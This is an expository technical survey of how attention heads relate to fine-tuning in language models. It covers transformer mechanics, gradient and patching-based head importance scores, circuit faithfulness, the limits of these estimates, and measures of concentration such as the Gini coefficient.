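# Task-specific attention heads and few-shot generalisation in the fine-tuning of language models

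## Attention heads, fine-tuning and the claims to be tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of a particular task or style of response. Fine-tuning often requires little data. A few thousand examples can be enough, sometimes far fewer, and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) tend to stay close to their pretrained values.

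One explanation is that pretraining has already produced most of the parts a task needs, and that fine-tuning changes which of them the model uses and how strongly. Researchers mostly take these parts to be attention heads, small units inside the network that carry information from one token to another. If this is right, researchers should be able to find the heads a task relies on, track their influence during fine-tuning, and perhaps need fewer examples by training only what has to change.

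### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore the original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the token's residual stream.

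Let $z$ be a table with one row per token, each row holding that token's residual stream. Leaving out normalisation steps, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, write a layer as two additions:

$$z' = z + \sum_h h(z), \qquad z'' = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(z')$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel and independently of one another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small conventional network that processes each row by itself, so the heads are the only route by which information gets from one token to another. Each head computes

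$$h(z) = A\,z\,W_V W_O$$

The matrix $W_V$ maps each token's vector of $d$ numbers to a much shorter vector, often 64 or 128 numbers long, called its value. $A$ holds the attention weights. Each of its rows belongs to one token and contains numbers between zero and one that sum to one, so multiplying by $A$ gives that token a weighted average of the values. $W_O$ then maps the average back to $d$ numbers so that it can be added to the residual stream. In models that generate text, the weights on later tokens are zero, so a head can use only the current token and earlier ones.

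The attention weights themselves come from $z$ through two more matrices:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(zW_Q)(zW_K)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the short vectors. Each token produces a query and a key, and a token reads most from the tokens whose keys best match its query. The softmax turns the raw match scores into weights that sum to one. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ settle where a head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it carries across, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. Fine-tuning could therefore change a head in several ways. It could make the head read from different tokens, or carry different information, or carry the same information with more force.

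*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example, much simpler than real mechanisms, of a head that copies. Given "Nobel Peace", the model should continue with "Prize". One head in the first layer always reads from the previous token, so in its table $A$ the row for "Peace" has a weight of one on "Nobel". The head's output at "Peace" is therefore a transformed copy of the vector for "Nobel", which is added to the residual stream at that position. The position now holds information about both words, and a neuron in the next layer's MLP responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize".

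The attention heads in a layer add their outputs together, so an experimenter can delete or rescale one head and leave the rest of that layer's sum unchanged. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has 512 heads, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 1,152. According to Elhage and colleagues, MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so fine-tuning could make many of its changes outside the heads.

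### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. This requires no labelled data, and the resulting model is called the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with pairs of an input $x$ and a desired output $y$. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, it starts from the pretrained weights $\Phi_0$ and looks for a change $\Delta\Phi$ that makes the following sum as large as possible:

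$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In words, the model should give high probability to each token of the desired output, given the input and the output so far.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so $\Delta\Phi$ contains as many numbers as the model does, 175 billion for GPT-3. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the matrices. For a frozen matrix $W_0$, the layer uses $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide (this $A$ is unrelated to the attention weights). Their shared inner dimension $r$, the rank, is small. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million numbers, and a rank-two addition to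 it holds about 49,000.

LoRA loses little performance by training so few parameters. Hu and colleagues trained only attention matrices, leaving the MLP layers frozen, and reported quality on par with or better than full fine-tuning across four model families. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two methods using the same model, task and number of passes over the data, and LoRA again matched or beat full fine-tuning on the trained task. So a low-rank change to the weights is often enough to learn a task. This gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing parts of the model, but it doesn't settle it, because a low-rank change can also give a head a new function.

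In-context learning does not change the weights. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern using only what it learned in earlier training. In small models without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues traced part of this ability to induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so a second "Mrs" in a text about Mrs Potter makes "Potter" more likely. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that, like the one in the Nobel example, reads from the previous token. At least one general-purpose skill is therefore located in identifiable heads before any fine-tuning.

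### The head studies of 2019

Three papers from 2019 did much to establish that heads have distinct roles. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied BERT, a pretrained model with 12 layers of 12 heads that reads text in both directions. For each head, Clark and colleagues recorded which other word received the most attention from each word, and checked whether the two were grammatically related. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7%. BERT had not been trained on grammatical labels. No single head was good at syntax in general. The best reached 34.5% over all relations, against 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Clark and colleagues also found that heads put most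 of their weight on a separator token when the relation they tracked was absent, and suggested that this was a way of doing nothing.

A large attention weight shows where a head reads from, but not whether the model's output depends on what it read. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how this doubt led researchers to move from observing heads to intervening on them. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset, and measures what gets worse. Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from a run on another input, and measures how the model's answer changes. For instance, one might take a head's output on "The Louvre is in", insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and see whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome".

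In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models whose encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, had 48 heads. They identified heads that attend to a neighbouring token, heads that follow a grammatical relation, and one head in the first layer that attends to the rarest words in the sentence. They then gave every encoder head a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. For English to Russian, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard score of translation quality, by 0.15. Their models differed by far more than this for other reasons. The heads with clear positional and grammatical roles were removed last.

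Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In an English–French translation model, removing a single encoder head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for half of those the translations improved. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads together, and 40% of BERT's, without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Voita and colleagues pruned much further, probably in large part because their encoder could adjust as heads were removed and because they did not prune the heads connecting encoder to decoder, which Michel and colleagues found to be the most sensitive.

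Attention heads can have specialised roles and still be dispensable, because a model may have more heads than roles. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model of attention, heads can be pruned until roughly one remains for each hidden feature of the data. This redundancy makes it harder to identify the heads behind a task. If two heads do the same work, removing either one changes little, so a test that removes heads one at a time will miss both.

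Michel and colleagues also tested whether the same heads are important on different data. They repeated the single-head ablations on text from another domain and found a correlation above 0.5 between the heads' effects on the two test sets. They took this as a sign that some heads are "universally" important. Both test sets used the same task, so the result doesn't show whether different tasks, such as translation and arithmetic, rely on different heads. It does suggest that some heads may matter for nearly every task, and these would appear in any list of heads important for a particular task without being specific to it.

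### Why so few examples suffice

The best-known case of learning from few examples is LIMA ("less is more for alignment"), a 2023 experiment. The LIMA team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). They hypothesised that almost all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and that a little instruction data is enough to unlock it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes the broader view, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that later training mostly selects a conversational style and a small set of behaviours.

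Style is perhaps easier to learn from little data, but tasks with definite answers can show a similar pattern. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting information, using between 10% and 100% of the training data. Training on 10% of the data produced a large improvement over the model before fine-tuning, and using more than 25% brought only modest further gains.

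Curves of this shape have more than one possible cause. The early examples may lead the model to apply abilities it already has, which is the reuse explanation. They may also have a simpler effect, such as teaching the expected answer format. Distinguishing these causes requires more than test scores, which is a reason to look inside the model.

### Three claims about heads and fine-tuning

Zhao, Du and colleagues studied the question at the level of attention heads in *Analyzing the Rapid Generalization of SFT*, a 2025 paper for the ACL conference in Vienna. An earlier version appeared in 2024 as *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*. Their motive was partly practical. Models of the time learned simple tasks quickly but did poorly on harder ones such as mathematical reasoning, for which good training examples are scarce. Researchers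 who knew what made the quick learning possible might be able to reproduce it where examples are few.

Zhao and colleagues call a head "activated" on a task if it influences the output there. Every head computes its output on every input, but the loss, the measure of error in training, depends on some heads more than others. The researchers estimate this dependence from gradients and get one number per head, called its head score here (their term is activation level). The activation pattern is the table of head scores for one model on one task, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. For a model of BERT's shape, it would be 12 by 12. This pattern differs from the attention weights, which determine what a head reads from. A head score doesn't show what a head does, so a rising score could mean that fine-tuning has amplified an old function or created a new one.

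The paper's opening claim is that "LLMs selectively activate task-specific attention heads during SFT". For this to hold, fine-tuning has to raise the scores of some heads much more than others, and those heads have to differ by task. The claim would be weakened if scores rose by about the same proportion in every head, if the same heads rose whatever the task, or if the differences between tasks were no larger than those between two training runs on one task. It would be weakened most if removing a task's supposed heads hurt unrelated tasks as much as the task itself, because the heads would then be important but not task-specific.

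The next claim is that "activation patterns for complex tasks are combinations of basic task patterns". A complex task here is one that needs two or more skills, each of which some basic task exercises alone. For example, solving a school puzzle about chickens and rabbits by writing a Python program takes both mathematical reasoning and coding. It would count against the claim if such a task relied heavily on heads that matter for neither skill by itself, such as heads that coordinate the two. It would also count against the claim if adding together the patterns of unrelated tasks reproduced the complex pattern as well as adding those of the relevant basic tasks. This is a real possibility, because heads that matter for every task are common to all the patterns.

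The remaining claim is that "changes in a few parameters can significantly impact activation patterns" after fine-tuning on a small number of samples. Patterns that stayed close to the base model's until training had used many thousands of examples would contradict it. A quick shift would support it only weakly if training on scrambled answers produced an equally large shift, or if performance on the task didn't improve. The words "a few parameters" need a separate test, because Zhao and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and an early change in the pattern doesn't show how many weights caused it. This part of the claim would fail if undoing all but a small part of the weight change also undid the shift.

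## Scoring how much a task relies on each head

All three claims rest on head scores, so what they mean depends on how researchers compute those scores. The most direct method is to delete a head and see how far the loss rises. Michel and colleagues did this by giving every head a switch, a number $\xi_h$ that multiplies the head's output before the layer adds the outputs together:

$$\sum_h \xi_h\, h(z)$$

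With every switch at one, the model is unchanged. Setting one switch to zero deletes that head, and the exact score is the change in the loss:

$$\Delta_h = L(\xi_h = 0) - L(\xi_h = 1)$$

A positive $\Delta_h$ means the head was helping. For language tasks, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, averaged over tokens. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 on that token.

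Exact ablation takes a lot of compute because every head needs its own run on every example. Testing the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples takes about 1.15 million runs, and repeating this for seven tasks at ten stages of fine-tuning would take about 80 million. Smaller components require far more runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron once per token, which gives 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

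### Replacing deletion with a gradient

Training a network already involves a backward pass, which computes how fast the loss would change if any number inside the model changed slightly. Researchers can use these gradients to estimate the effect of deleting a head without deleting it. If the loss were a straight line in $\xi_h$, moving the switch from one to zero would change the loss by minus the slope:

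$$\Delta_h \approx -\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\bigg|_{\xi_h=1}$$

Michel and colleagues score a head by the average size of this slope:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,h^T\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial h}\right|$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over examples. The second form follows from the chain rule, because the switch multiplies every entry of the head's output, so the gradient with respect to the switch is the sum of each entry times that entry's gradient. One forward and one backward pass per example are enough to score all the heads. Michel and colleagues also divide the scores in each layer by their overall size, so the normalised scores rank heads within a layer but cannot show that one layer matters more than another.

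When Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of the estimate $I_h$, their models kept more of their performance than when they used the order from exact single-head ablations, whose effect $I_h$ approximates. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) saw the same on BERT with 200 examples in *Self-Attention Attribution*. A likely reason is that the exact ablations measured accuracy or BLEU, while $I_h$ uses the gradient of the loss. Accuracy on 200 examples changes in steps of half a percentage point, so many heads tie, whereas the loss also reflects changes too small to flip any answer.

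Both rankings soon become outdated once pruning starts. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) points out that removing any head changes the gradients of the others, so the scores need to be recomputed at each step. A head's score therefore describes its contribution while all the other heads are in place.

### The score that Zhao and colleagues use

Zhao and colleagues define the activation level of head $h$ in layer $l$ through its attention weights, not its output. Writing $A$ for the table of attention weights, as before, their formula is

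$$AL_{l,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{l,h}^T\,\frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial A_{l,h}}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. Taken literally, this doesn't give a number. For a text of $n$ tokens both $A$ and its gradient are $n \times n$ tables, and so is their matrix product. Texts of different lengths would give tables of different sizes, which nobody could average. The formula makes sense if the product means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, $\sum_{ij} A_{ij}\,\partial L/\partial A_{ij}$, which gives one number per example.

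Read this way, the score equals the one from the head's output. Let $U = zW_VW_O$, so that row $j$ of $U$ is what token $j$ would contribute if the head read it with a weight of one. The head's output is then $h = AU$, or entry by entry

$$h_{ik} = \sum_j A_{ij}U_{jk}$$

By the chain rule, the gradient on one attention weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{ik}}\,U_{jk}$$

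Multiplying by $A_{ij}$, summing over $i$ and $j$, and collecting the terms that make up $h_{ik}$ gives

$$\sum_{ij} A_{ij}\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = \sum_{ik}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{ik}}\sum_j A_{ij}U_{jk} = \sum_{ik} h_{ik}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{ik}} = \frac{d}{d\beta}\,L\big((1+\beta)\,h\big)\bigg|_{\beta=0}$$

The last step holds because multiplying the whole output by $1+\beta$ changes each entry $h_{ik}$ at the rate $h_{ik}$. Since $1+\beta$ plays the same role as the switch $\xi_h$, this is also the slope that Michel and colleagues use. The score is thus the rate at which the loss would change if the head became slightly stronger while reading from the same tokens and carrying the same information. (Some adaptation methods train such a factor for each head.)

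Suppose a head reads from two tokens with weights 0.3 and 0.7, and the gradients of the loss on those weights are −0.4 and 0.1. Its score is

$$0.3 \times (-0.4) + 0.7 \times 0.1 = -0.05$$

To check this against the output, suppose the head's output is a single number, the two tokens contribute 4 and −1 per unit of weight, and the gradient on the output is −0.1. The gradients on the weights are then −0.4 and 0.1, as required. The output is $0.3 \times 4 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.5$, and multiplying it by its gradient again gives −0.05. Making this head 10% stronger would therefore lower the loss by about 0.005. By the same linear approximation, deleting the head would raise the loss by about 0.05.

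The score doesn't measure what would happen if the head read from different tokens. In the example, moving 0.1 of attention weight from the second token to the first would lower the loss by about 0.05, ten times the gain from the 10% strengthening. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and the same gradients, the score would be zero, but the same move would help just as much. Fine-tuning could therefore greatly improve performance on a task by redirecting a head whose score in the base model is close to zero.

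The score also differs from the size of a head's attention weights. Hao and colleagues found that, in a fine-tuned BERT, large attention weights on the separator token contributed little to the prediction. This fits the earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply to the input. They then removed heads from each layer, ranking them either by average attention weight or by a gradient-based score. Removing just the two heads per layer with the highest gradient-based scores caused an extreme fall in accuracy, while removing heads by attention weight had a much weaker effect.

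### Signed and absolute averages

For a single example, the two scores agree except for sign, but their averages over several examples can differ in size. Suppose the head described above scores −0.05 on the first example and +0.05 on a second. The signed mean is zero, while the mean of the absolute values is 0.05. Zhao and colleagues' formula has no absolute value around the product, so this head would look inactive. Their text mentions absolute values of attention scores, but that makes no difference because attention weights are never negative.

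Michel and colleagues call the absolute value "crucial" for this reason. Hao and colleagues, whose work Zhao and colleagues cite as an inspiration, had already replaced the head's output with attention weights in Michel's score but kept the absolute value. Kramár and colleagues also average absolute values in their estimates.

The signed mean is the slope of the average loss, so when it is zero, it correctly indicates that strengthening the head by the same small amount on every example would have no net effect. This makes it useful for deciding whether to strengthen a head, but misleading as a measure of whether the model depends on it. The absolute mean, however, gives a positive score even to a head whose small effects vary at random. Reporting both would reveal heads that help on some examples and hurt on others.

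Sign conventions also differ between papers. With a signed score like Zhao and colleagues', a head that lowers the loss gets a negative number. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) puts a minus sign in front of its score, so a helpful component gets a positive number. Readers therefore need to know the convention to interpret a statement that fine-tuning "increased" a head's score. Under the first convention, a change from −0.05 to −0.01 increases the score but means the head has less influence.

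### Patching from a corrupted prompt

Setting a head's output to zero, known as zero ablation, removes everything the head contributes, including work that has little to do with the task. It can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) cites a warning that zero ablation may break a model even when the deleted component was unimportant. Activation patching avoids this by replacing the head's output with its real output from another prompt.

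The other prompt, usually called the corrupted prompt, differs from the clean one in a detail that changes the answer. To study subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should predict "are", with "The key on the cabinet", after which it should predict "is". They also study indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in this field. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted version replaces the second "John" with a third name, so the model has no good reason to prefer Mary over John.

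Let $h$ be a head's output on the clean prompt and $h'$ its output on the corrupted one. Attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping in $h'$ with the same straight-line approximation as before:

$$\Delta_h \approx (h'-h)^T\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

Setting $h'=0$ in this formula gives $-h^T\,\partial L/\partial h$, which is the scaling score with its sign reversed. Michel's and Zhao's gradient scores therefore amount to attribution patching with a replacement of zero.

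The choice of replacement affects which heads score highly. A head that does the same work on "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" has almost the same output on both, so $h'-h$ and the head's score are close to zero, even though zeroing the head might ruin the prediction. These low scores help in finding task-specific heads, since a well-chosen pair of prompts filters out many general-purpose heads.

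Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the method to connections. Since every component reads from the residual stream, each earlier component $u$ has a connection, or edge, to each later component $v$. With $o_u$ and $o'_u$ for the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, the score of an edge is

$$\mathrm{EAP}(u \to v) = (o'_u - o_u)^T\,\nabla_v L(x)$$

where $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 heads, has 32,491 edges. EAP scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. Edge scores can pick up a change that head scores miss, such as a later head starting to use the output of an earlier head that has itself stayed the same.

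A single gradient can be badly misleading. If the loss happens to be flat at the clean prompt, the gradient is near zero even though a full swap would change the loss a great deal. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a network's output to its inputs. They blend the two prompts by mixing their token vectors, compute the gradient for several mixtures, and average:

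$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}(u \to v) = (o'_u - o_u)^T\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\right)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. The sum starts near the corrupted prompt and ends at the clean one. Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$, so the method needs about five times as many gradient computations as EAP. The method mixes the prompts position by position, so they must have the same number of tokens.

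### What to measure

A score also depends on the quantity whose gradient the researcher takes. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues use the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. When a task has many right answers, they use a difference in probability. For example, after "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", they add the probabilities of the endings from 42 to 99 and subtract those of the endings from 00 to 41. Higher is better for both measures, so they multiply each by −1 to get a loss.

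Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers can use it on any task to compare the patched model's predictions with the original ones, because it does not require a list of right and wrong answers. Plain EAP cannot use it because EAP takes its gradient in the unpatched model on the clean prompt. The two distributions are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and every edge would score zero. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because it takes gradients on blended prompts, where they are not zero.

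These measures rely on short answers and a natural corrupted version of each prompt. A mathematics problem with a worked solution of several hundred tokens has no obvious corrupted version, which is one practical reason to use the ordinary loss and replace each head's output with zero. Zhang and colleagues did this for models solving mathematics problems, computing the loss on the first part of each model's own solution.

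### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers often use edge scores to pick out a circuit, a small part of the network meant to account for a behaviour on its own. They keep the edges with the largest scores and then test the selection. Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean prompts but replace what flows along every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. If the circuit contains what the task needs, the model should still behave as it did. They express the result as

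$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the performance of the circuit (not the number of steps above). If the logit difference is 3 on clean prompts and −1 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reaches 2.4 has a faithfulness of $3.4/4 = 0.85$. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least this value with 1–2% of the edges.

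They select edges by the absolute size of the score, so a circuit includes components that work against the correct answer. Keeping only the helpful edges would give a circuit that performs better but describes the model less accurately. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee completeness, because a circuit can match the model's performance while leaving out one component that helps and another that hurts, if their effects cancel.

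On six tasks with GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. The difference was greatest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP layer too low. On IOI, scored by logit difference, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's advantage seems to come from its better ranking of the few dozen most important edges, although EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to that from exact patching.

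In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied EAP-IG to models at successive points in fine-tuning on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks. They kept 5% of the edges and defined faithfulness differently:

$$1 - \frac{|F(M)-F(C)|}{F(M)}$$

$F(M)$ and $F(C)$ are the performance of the full model and of the circuit. On most tasks the result was above 80% throughout, including before fine-tuning, when the model answered poorly. This is possible because a faithful circuit reproduces what the model does, right or wrong. Unlike the formula of Hanna and colleagues, this one doesn't subtract performance on corrupted prompts, so percentages from the two are not comparable. If a model scored 3 on clean prompts and 2.5 on corrupted ones, a circuit with no edges would get 83% by this formula and zero by theirs.

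A circuit can also show how much a task relies on components other than attention heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used EAP-IG to score heads and whole MLP layers together. MLP layers made up 93.5% of the components in the circuits selected for one Gemma 2 model and 98.5% for another. A high share is to be expected because an MLP layer is much larger than a head, but a study that scores only heads would miss all of these layers.

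### How far the estimates can be trusted

The gradient score exactly measures the effect of strengthening a head slightly. Errors arise when researchers use it to predict the effect of deleting or replacing a head, because that is a large change.

Saturation is the best understood source of error. When one attention weight is already close to one, the softmax is nearly flat, so small changes in the match scores hardly affect it. For example, if a match score puts the weight at 0.9997 and patching lowers that score by 10, the weight falls to about 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003. Kramár and colleagues found many cases in which patching a query or key had a large effect that the gradient missed. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less computation than two extra forward passes. Importance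 scores based on a head's attention weights or output avoid the flat part of that head's own softmax, because they start after it. Saturation in later heads can still affect these scores, so they can underestimate the importance of a head whose role is to direct where later heads attend.

Kramár and colleagues describe a second kind of miss, in which a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To fix this, they recompute the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results. This breaks up the cancellation but requires a backward pass for every layer.

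*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the overall error on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. The error was consistently worst on tasks that involve recalling facts. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names fell from 7th place to 27th because the gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

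Zhang and Wang propose adding a curvature term to correct the estimate. The leading part of the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^T H\delta$, where $\delta = h'-h$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measured output, and it can be computed with one additional backward pass. Dividing the size of this term by that of the original estimate gives a warning score. For the misplaced GPT-2 head, the score was 1.32, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved the head up to 12th place. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error for IOI from 20% to 8%, and to 4% when they divided the change into five steps. For factual recall, the error fell only from 53% to 49%, even with five steps.

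Other approximations produce quite different rankings. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution from one layer to the next. The average rank correlation between the two methods' component scores on the same example was only 0.36. For the same task, 23% of the components selected by either method were selected by both. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a 56% overlap by the same measure, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Neither method's list can be treated as the set of heads for a task without further testing. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimate as a filter and then patching the highest-ranked components one by one, which is practical because there are few of them.

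### Dependence on the corrupted prompt

Even exact patching doesn't yield a fixed property of a head. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the exact score as a function of three things: the component, the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt. To vary the corruption gradually, they added random noise of increasing strength to GPT-2 small's token vectors, and the selected circuit changed with the strength. (Scores also vary with the sample of examples, a separate problem.)

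Researchers who study fine-tuning often choose a corruption for convenience. Wang and colleagues corrupt addition and subtraction problems by changing the operation, so that "12 + 7" becomes "12 − 7". Both prompts contain the same numbers, so heads that only carry the numbers to the end of the prompt should score low, even though the model could not add without them. For number sequences, the same researchers change one of the terms, which should favour the heads that carry numbers. Differences between the circuits for the two tasks would therefore partly reflect the different corruptions.

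In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score heads without using corrupted prompts. They average the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt, which removes much of the variation due to wording. In each layer, they then find the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation across prompts, and score each head by its share in those directions. In GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads for IOI all belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand. They tested the method only on GPT-2 small and another model of similar size, so it is unclear how well it would work on the seven- or eight-billion-parameter models that fine-tuning studies tend to use.

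### Scores after training

Head scores from before and after fine-tuning are hard to compare because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct token. When the loss is the negative log probability of the correct token, its gradient with respect to that token's logit is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token. If fine-tuning raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.98, the gradient's magnitude falls from 0.8 to 0.02. Every head's score contains this factor, so all the scores could fall about fortyfold even if the model relied on the same heads to the same degree.

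Once full fine-tuning has converged, the signed mean over the training examples is zero for every head, even for heads that the model cannot do without. This is because multiplying a head's output by $1+\beta$ has the same effect as multiplying its matrix $W_O$ by $1+\beta$. Full fine-tuning can change $W_O$, and at convergence no small change to the weights lowers the average training loss. Real training runs usually stop earlier, and scores on test examples need not be zero, so in practice the values will be small rather than zero. In the base model, by contrast, a large signed mean shows that the task would benefit from making the head stronger or weaker. The signed score is therefore closer to a measure of how much the head still needs adjusting than of how much the task relies on it.

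Averaging absolute values avoids the second problem but not the first. Dividing each table of scores by its total removes a shrinkage common to all heads, but it also hides any real change in the overall level. The logit difference helps when the task has one clear wrong answer to compare with, because its gradient with respect to the two logits doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident.

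Choosing comparable examples helps too. Zhang, Hao and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using only questions that both models answered correctly. They discarded very short and very long answers, required the two answers to be similar in length, and then cut all answers off at the same number of tokens. These controls prevent differences in accuracy and length from being mistaken for differences in internal structure. The controls don't equalise confidence, since two models can give the same correct answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99.

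## Comparing head scores before and after fine-tuning

To see how fine-tuning changed a model's heads, researchers score every head in both the base model and the fine-tuned one, using the same test examples, loss and formula. Fine-tuning doesn't add or remove heads, so the fifth head of layer 12, for example, exists in both models, and researchers can subtract one model's activation pattern from the other's. The two patterns can help answer three questions: how much a few heads dominate the scores, how similar the patterns of different tasks are, and where in the network the changes occurred.

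### Measuring concentration

The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income inequality, is zero when all heads have equal scores and close to one when a single head has nearly the whole total. For $n$ heads with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|s_i-s_j|}{2n\sum_i s_i}$$

If a model has four heads that score 9, 1, 1 and 1 on a maths task, the top head differs from each of the others by 8, and the others don't differ among themselves. The differences add up to 48 when every pair is counted in both directions. The scores add up to 12, so $G = 48/(2\times4\times12) = 0.50$. If fine-tuning changes the scores to 6, 3, 2 and 1, the differences add up to 32 and the scores still add up to 12, so $G$ falls to 0.33.

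The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores divided by their mean $\mu$. In the example it falls from 1.15 to 0.62. Kurtosis measures how extreme the extreme values are:

$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(s_i-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

Because of the fourth power, the few heads furthest from the mean determine most of it. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

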